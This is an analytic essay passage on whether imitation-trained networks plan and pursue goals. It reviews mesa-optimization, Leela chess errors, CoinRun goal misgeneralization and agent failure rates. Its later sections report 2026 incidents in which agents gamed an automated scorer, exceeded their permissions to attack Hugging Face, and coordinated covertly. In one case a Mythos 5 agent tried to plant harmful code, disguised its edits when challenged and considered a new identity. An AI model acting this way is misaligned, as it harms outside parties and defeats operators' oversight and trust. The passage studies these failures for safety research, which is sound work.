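A network can also run an optimization without choosing any action. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposes that next-token training can make a network fit a small model to the sequence it is reading and then use that model to predict the next item.

Take the sequence 8, 4, 2. Suppose the network assumes that each number is w times the one before but doesn't know w. It could look for the w that minimises

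L(w) = ½[(4 − 8w)² + (2 − 4w)²].

Gradient descent starts from a guess and moves it in the direction that reduces the error. At w = 0, the slope of L is −(8 × 4 + 4 × 2) = −40. Subtracting 1/80 of the slope from w gives 0.5, the right answer, so the predicted next number is 1.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training produces a transformer that works this way, taking one step of gradient descent at each position, starting from zero, on the error over the sequence so far. The transformer recovers the true pattern only under a stronger condition. The sequence 16, 8, 4 shows why a single step can fail. The slope at w = 0 is now −160, so the same step size gives w = 2 instead of the correct 0.5, and the network predicts 8 instead of 2.

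The network in this proof is trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. The evidence is a mathematical derivation rather than an intervention on a working model. Von Oswald and colleagues call the process mesa-optimization, but its only objective is to fit the numbers already in the sequence. More powerful optimization would improve the network's predictions without creating an incentive to change which numbers come next.

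An imitator that works this way may still make systematic errors. The network in the example overestimates w for every sequence that starts with large numbers because its step size suits smaller ones, not because it has a wrong goal.

### From look-ahead to an outcome in the world

A language model that writes towards "rabbit" at the end of a line of verse is planning several words ahead. The plan ends with the line, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the model would act on anything outside the text to produce that word. In the discussion under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger describes a common intuition that training to predict is fairly safe because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world. He thinks the intuition has some merit but could create false confidence, since a system may behave *as if* it sought influence if the task it learned involves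 doing so.

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can pursue a distant outcome, provided that each calculation favours positions that lead towards it. Leela plays whole games well in this way, without any search. Like the harbour imitator, the network needs no memory of its earlier plans. Forty separate calculations add up to a coherent attempt to win because every move serves that end.

An imitator would be dangerous in the way Krueger fears only if it also worked towards a different outcome from the demonstrator's, and its planning kept working in situations where the difference matters.

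### Chess puzzles solved inside the network and lost at the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network's mistakes on positions that most likely never occurred in its training. They read off the move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the move read from an earlier layer was the winning one, but the final output was a losing or weaker move. They collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles.

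The team repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues in these positions and found that the look-ahead still worked, with somewhat smaller effects. Activity at the square of the player's next move still influenced the probability of the correct move, and a classifier could read that next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The mistakes followed a pattern. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, giving up material for a later gain. In 68% of them, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later ones gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king.

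To test whether this preference for safety caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal activity to weaken it. A change that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved. The preference therefore helps in some positions, even among puzzles that often reward sacrifices.

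To test whether the network had faithfully copied a demonstrator that itself played too safely, the team ran that demonstrator, the original search procedure, on the forgotten puzzles. The search spent an average of 93.1% of its effort on the correct move and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network's mistakes were therefore imitation errors, and training on such positions would have pushed it towards the solution.

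The network's aim doesn't seem to have changed either. It also estimates each player's chance of winning, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it gave the player a better chance after the correct move than after the move it chose. The most natural reading is that a habit of safe play, useful in ordinary games, outweighed the result of the look-ahead. The final layer contributes most of this habit, but it also makes the network a much better player overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the final layer 1,670.

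Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing an imitator of a planner in unfamiliar situations. Its result fits the view that errors are fixed biases better than it fits either extreme view. The network still planned, but it erred because a preference biased its moves towards caution in many different positions. The choice of puzzles partly explains why the errors were cautious, since puzzles with a winning sacrifice reveal when a player is too careful, but a network that attacked too readily would do well on many of them.

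For the same reason, habits are not a reliable restraint on a copied planner. If the demonstrator usually acted boldly, the imitator might learn bold habits. The network also still had the ability to find the sacrifice, and a single change to its activity was enough to bring it out. An unusual input might have a similar effect.

### Keeping a skill but changing the aim

The chess network's planning was still directed at the same goal, but it lost influence over the network's move. This failure differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

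The standard example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by RL on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies, to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 in all. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles competently along the way.

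"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. The agent became more likely to pursue the coin as Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in a larger share of the training levels.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that modest variety in where the coins were placed could be enough to teach an agent to collect them anywhere in the level. Their agent learned to do so after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. Cohen's answer to Krueger relies on a similar effect.

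CoinRun shows that a capable system can go wrong consistently and competently, which we wouldn't expect if its errors were random noise. But it doesn't show that the agent plans, because a rule such as "keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same runs. To show that the agent is pursuing the end of the level, an experimenter would need to block the usual route and see whether the agent took an unfamiliar detour, perhaps by first going left.

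The agent also learned from reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about imitators. But the ambiguity does not depend on RL. Suppose a person plays the same training levels and an imitator learns to copy the recorded button presses. In every recording the person reaches both the coin and the end of the level, so the recordings do not show which one the person wanted. The imitator might learn either goal, or it might learn no goal and only associate certain views of the level with certain buttons.

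Some imitators make a related error. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the robot arms that reached for a missing bottle kept some of their skill and applied it in the wrong place. But unlike the CoinRun agent, which could cross levels with new layouts, they coped badly with rearranged scenes, so their behaviour looks more like a memorised movement than competent pursuit of a different goal.

### An experiment on the missing time limit

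Krueger's worry about time limits involves both parts of the problem, since the imitator would have to plan well and over a longer horizon than its demonstrator. His 2019 post reports no experiment on it, and the studies above do not test it because none compares an imitator with a demonstrator whose horizon the researchers deliberately limited.

A small version of the test could use chess. The demonstrator could be a search program that looks exactly three half-moves ahead and chooses the line with the best material balance. A second program would look nine half-moves ahead. The experimenter would record the first program's moves, keep only positions in which both programs choose the same move, and train a network on those recordings by imitation alone. The recordings would then fit both horizons, as the harbour manager's records did.

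The test positions would separate the two. Suppose a player can give up a rook, worth five points, and win a queen, worth nine, on the fifth half-move. The three-step program's search stops before the queen is won, so it values the sacrifice at −5 and picks a quiet move worth 0. The nine-step program's search covers the whole exchange and values it at +4. An imitator that offered the rook would be choosing like a planner with a longer horizon.

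The choice of move alone would not show what the network had learned. A network might sacrifice the rook because the position resembles others in which an attacking move was right. To test this, the experimenter could disrupt the activity at the square where the queen will be captured and see whether the network still made the sacrifice. A network that chose a quiet move might have learned the three-step limit, or it might have found the longer plan and then overridden it, as in the forgotten puzzles. Reading the preferred move at earlier layers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

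A more informative version of the experiment would add a few recorded decisions that reveal the limit. In the idealised harbour calculation, one such decision was enough to overcome the wrong planner's initial advantage. An experimenter could add 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 of them to a million ordinary decisions and measure how quickly a real network learned the limit. If a handful were enough, Cohen's reply would look strong for neural networks as well as for ideal predictors. If even 1,000 made little difference, broad human data would offer less protection than he expects.

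The result is hard to predict, because the rules a network learns most easily may not be the ones assumed in Krueger's argument. Leaving out a time limit makes a rule shorter to write down, but calculating nine half-moves ahead takes more work than calculating three. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of calculation per move, so the shorter horizon may be easier to learn. In the harbour problem, however, a network could value a long lease by multiplying one year's profit by the number of years left, so a longer horizon would take almost no extra calculation.

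A simulated harbour would therefore be a closer test of the original worry than chess is. The demonstrator would be a program that adds up three years of profit, and the test would introduce an option to take control of the port, which would become profitable only later. If the imitator took control, the experimenter could undo its first step and see whether it found another route to control that was not in any recording.

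Another proposal, from a commenter under Krueger's post, is to catch such an imitator during training by pairing it with a second network that tries to tell its actions from the human's. The second network would not need to be very capable to predict that a person who had never seized a laboratory by force probably wouldn't do so in a new situation. To catch subtler ways of taking control, the commenter wanted it to examine the imitator's internal states as well. Krueger doubted that engineers would achieve such exact imitation in time for it to be useful.

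An overseer that examined an imitator's internal states and reacted to every plan it could detect would raise many false alarms. In the verse experiments, most of the large models that Ma and Rui tested carried information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there. In the chess experiments, Leela often found a winning sacrifice that it did not play. To know which plans matter, the overseer would have to test whether changing them changes what the imitator does.

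## Whether failures hold together over many steps, and whether imitation is the cause

Choosing a chess move or a rhyme takes only a few steps of planning, but causing a catastrophe would probably take hours or days of connected work. Most evidence about runs of that length comes from AI agents, which are language models that can operate a computer. Almost all of these agents were trained by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation.

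### Failing at a constant rate

If an agent's failures are unrelated slips, its chance of failing in the next minute should not depend on how long it has already worked. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this rule fitted data from METR fairly well. METR, a research organisation, had tested agents on 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity.

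METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs for it. An agent's 50% horizon, H, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If the failure rate is constant, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so it should complete a quarter of tasks that take 118 minutes. Its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, which is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considers the difference within the margin of error.

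Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that an agent that fails any one of them fails the whole task. He also takes the result as a sign that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Both suggestions fit the view that errors are scattered.

However, the data record only whether a run failed, not how it failed. Suppose an imitator piloting a cargo ship had the same small chance every hour of starting an elaborate theft. Its record of safe arrivals would follow Ord's curve exactly, even though every failure was a planned theft. A constant failure rate is therefore evidence that failures begin at random, but they may still be well organised.

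In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a formula in which the failure rate can change during a task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent would complete about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% if the rate were constant. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A constant rate would make them about three times shorter.

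Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that in each hour an agent fails 10% of its surviving runs on the easy tasks and 50% on the hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
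| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |

The failure rate seems to fall, but only because most of the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. METR fits a particular family of curves to its data. If such a curve has an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, it could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates, and more precise measurements of the curve would not show which.

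Zhao solves this by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. In the table, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if it is easy and 25% of the time if it is hard, or 53% overall, which is also the success rate for a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two figures match for any mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. If the failure rate instead grew in proportion to the time spent, two hours would carry four times the risk of one. A single attempt at a two-hour task would then succeed 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time on easy tasks and 0.5⁴, or 6%, on hard ones. The average would be 36% instead of 53%.

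The chance of two successes on a task of length t equals the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the median estimate of 1/k was about 0.39, so two successes were about as likely as one success on a task 1.3 times as long, rather than twice as long. The 95% intervals for all five models implied a failure rate that rises during a task, and no model's interval implied a falling rate.

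The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. In METR's newer data, the rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. Longer tasks may be harder for agents in ways that human times don't reflect. Zhao says only experiments on the same task at several lengths could distinguish this from a rising rate. Zhao also relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

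In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each subtask was very simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run, so the difficulty of individual steps does not explain the failures. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a similar test, reports that a later version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year. It also points out that final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail. An agent might lose money through a hundred unrelated mistakes, or through one false belief about a delivery that distorts every later decision.

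### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether one mistake makes the next more likely, using a task that requires no planning. A model received a list of words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it got one word from the list, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

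The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right.

To find the cause, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model could see in its history, the less accurate it was on turn 100, so the length of the history doesn't explain the whole decline. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after a history of correct answers, became less accurate when the history contained errors.

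Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training to predict text. If a transcript is full of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a plausible continuation. They call this a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". Emergent misalignment may involve a similar drift.

The team also looked for this effect in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough because the team searched the notes for signs of repeated mistakes and judged each case by hand.

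These results are evidence that the errors in a run are not independent. They are weaker evidence that the errors serve a goal, because nothing suggests that the wrong totals build towards a particular number or that the endless searching has a purpose. A history of mistakes makes further mistakes likely without favouring the ones a plan would need. The same tendency would be more dangerous if the history contained the first steps of a fraud.

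Agents have become better at escaping such loops. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting to its mistakes and less likely to repeat actions that had failed. This ability makes an agent more useful, but it can also help the agent find another way to do something its operators have forbidden.

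### Sustained unauthorised action in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, on a set of computer-security tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

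The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve in the permitted way. According to the investigators, these agents were trying to get a pass from an automated scorer anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, so they had not merely misunderstood the rules.

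The agents kept to this aim when their circumstances changed. They worked at once on several ways to fool the scorer, and hundreds of them left other projects when the attack on Hugging Face began to look promising. When an agent in charge of one part of the work stopped replying, a teammate waited for objections and then took over. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many stopped early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, so nobody knows how long they would have continued.

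The coordination was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Other agents interfered with one another's work. Much of the effort was also unnecessary, because the agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built such a check. A long series of actions can be coherent even if it rests on a false belief.

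The 700 agents read one another's messages, so one agent's plan could cause many others' actions. They therefore can't be counted as 700 independent examples of goal pursuit. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. This weakens the argument that many AI systems would keep one another in check, at least for copies of the same model that can communicate.

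The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found its analysis unreliable and warn that it may have made the agents seem more coordinated than they were.

A smaller case comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted security challenges. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

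Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained attempt by a single Mythos 5 agent to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

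This agent meets the standard for goal pursuit better than the robots that reached for a missing bottle, because it changed its behaviour when it met an obstacle and kept working towards the same end. An error in the instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI reports that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

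As with the insecure-code models, comparing runs would miss this persistence. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 1 − 9/43, or 0.79. The runs were also not fully separate, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought it was in a simulation, it might behave differently if it knew that real people were involved, but the steps it took would still have worked together towards one outcome.

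The two incidents are hard to describe as industrial accidents, the kind of failure Sohl-Dickstein expects. But he makes an exception for harmful goals that training has directly rewarded, and passing an automated test is close to what RL often rewards. In both incidents, the agents seem to have pursued roughly the aim they were given, by means their operators had not authorised, and neither incident revealed a hidden goal unrelated to the task.

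### Imitation or reinforcement learning

These agents had learned by RL after imitation, so the incidents show that such systems can fail coherently, but not that imitation is the cause. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. About 95% of the agents they studied used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI withheld some details of that model's training.

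OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If runs that used a message board earned more reward, RL would have strengthened the habit, but neither statement shows that this happened. METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour can be traced to particular RL runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

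RL may have produced the goal-seeking itself, since it can reward a system for passing a test by any method the test doesn't detect. It also lets a system practise recovering from its own mistakes. If so, a pure imitator given an impossible task might give up, or loop without making progress like the agent in the online shop.

Alternatively, RL may have strengthened what imitation had already taught. People write about cheating on tests, recruiting helpers and using false names. The Hugging Face agents also set up mailboxes, rules about who could change shared files, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. Engineers have written at length about such practices, so the agents more likely learned them from text than through a separate reward for each. RL is also not the only way to teach recovery from errors, since DAgger does it by imitation.

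Both accounts can be partly right. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an imitator has an independent 10% chance of taking each one. It will complete the plan about once in ten billion attempts. If RL raises each chance to 90%, the system will complete the plan about 35% of the time. In this case, imitation taught the system every step, but without RL it would almost never complete the whole plan.

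Researchers can separate the two contributions by comparing base models, models fine-tuned by imitation and RL-trained models on the same tests. Sinha and colleagues made a related comparison with Qwen3 models that had learned by RL to reason before answering. These "thinking" models were about equally accurate on turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The team suggests that RL may make a model less inclined to continue the text in front of it and more inclined to pursue success at the task. If so, RL reduces one source of confused behaviour and makes it easier for a model to pursue an aim over many steps.

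But the team also offers an explanation that does not depend on this change. The thinking models could not see their earlier reasoning, and they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also did better when the team removed old turns from view.

Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop past errors from affecting them. When the team also hid the models' earlier reasoning, the models stopped reasoning step by step, so the team could not test whether step-by-step reasoning with the earlier reasoning hidden would be enough. Qwen3 users can switch thinking on and off, so the comparison was partly between two ways of running a model, not between models with and without RL.

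A comparison between two DeepSeek models has a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably carry out even four additions in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained with RL to reason, managed more than 100. But R1 wrote out its reasoning first, and ordinary models also improved considerably when asked to do this, so RL does not explain the whole difference.

METR's data on long tasks include two early base models, GPT-2 and davinci-002, but they help little. Zhao could not get a reliable estimate for GPT-2, and the estimate for davinci-002 breaks a limit his model implies. Both base models are also far weaker than recent agents, so RL would not be the only possible reason for a difference between the two groups.

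Shorter tests give some support to the idea that RL strengthens what imitation has taught. In Maar and colleagues' rhyme experiments, base models planned a little, and versions with further training planned more. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model fine-tuned only by imitation. Neither result shows that a pure imitator would pursue a forbidden aim for hours.

A direct test would train two agents from the same base model. One would learn from recordings of people doing computer tasks, and the other would learn the same tasks by RL. The experimenter would stop training when both completed ordinary tasks equally often, since an agent with too little skill cannot sustain any plan. Both would then face impossible tasks in a sealed simulation. Whenever an agent tried a forbidden solution, the experimenter would block the attempt and record whether the agent gave up, repeated itself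 or found another way to the same end. If only the RL-trained agent kept finding new ways, RL would be the likely source of the persistence.

The source of the recordings would also matter. If they came from RL-trained agents instead of people, an imitator could learn to cheat persistently without receiving a reward, much as the Leela network learned to look ahead by copying a program that searches. Its coherent misconduct would not be an imitation error, because it would have copied its demonstrator accurately.
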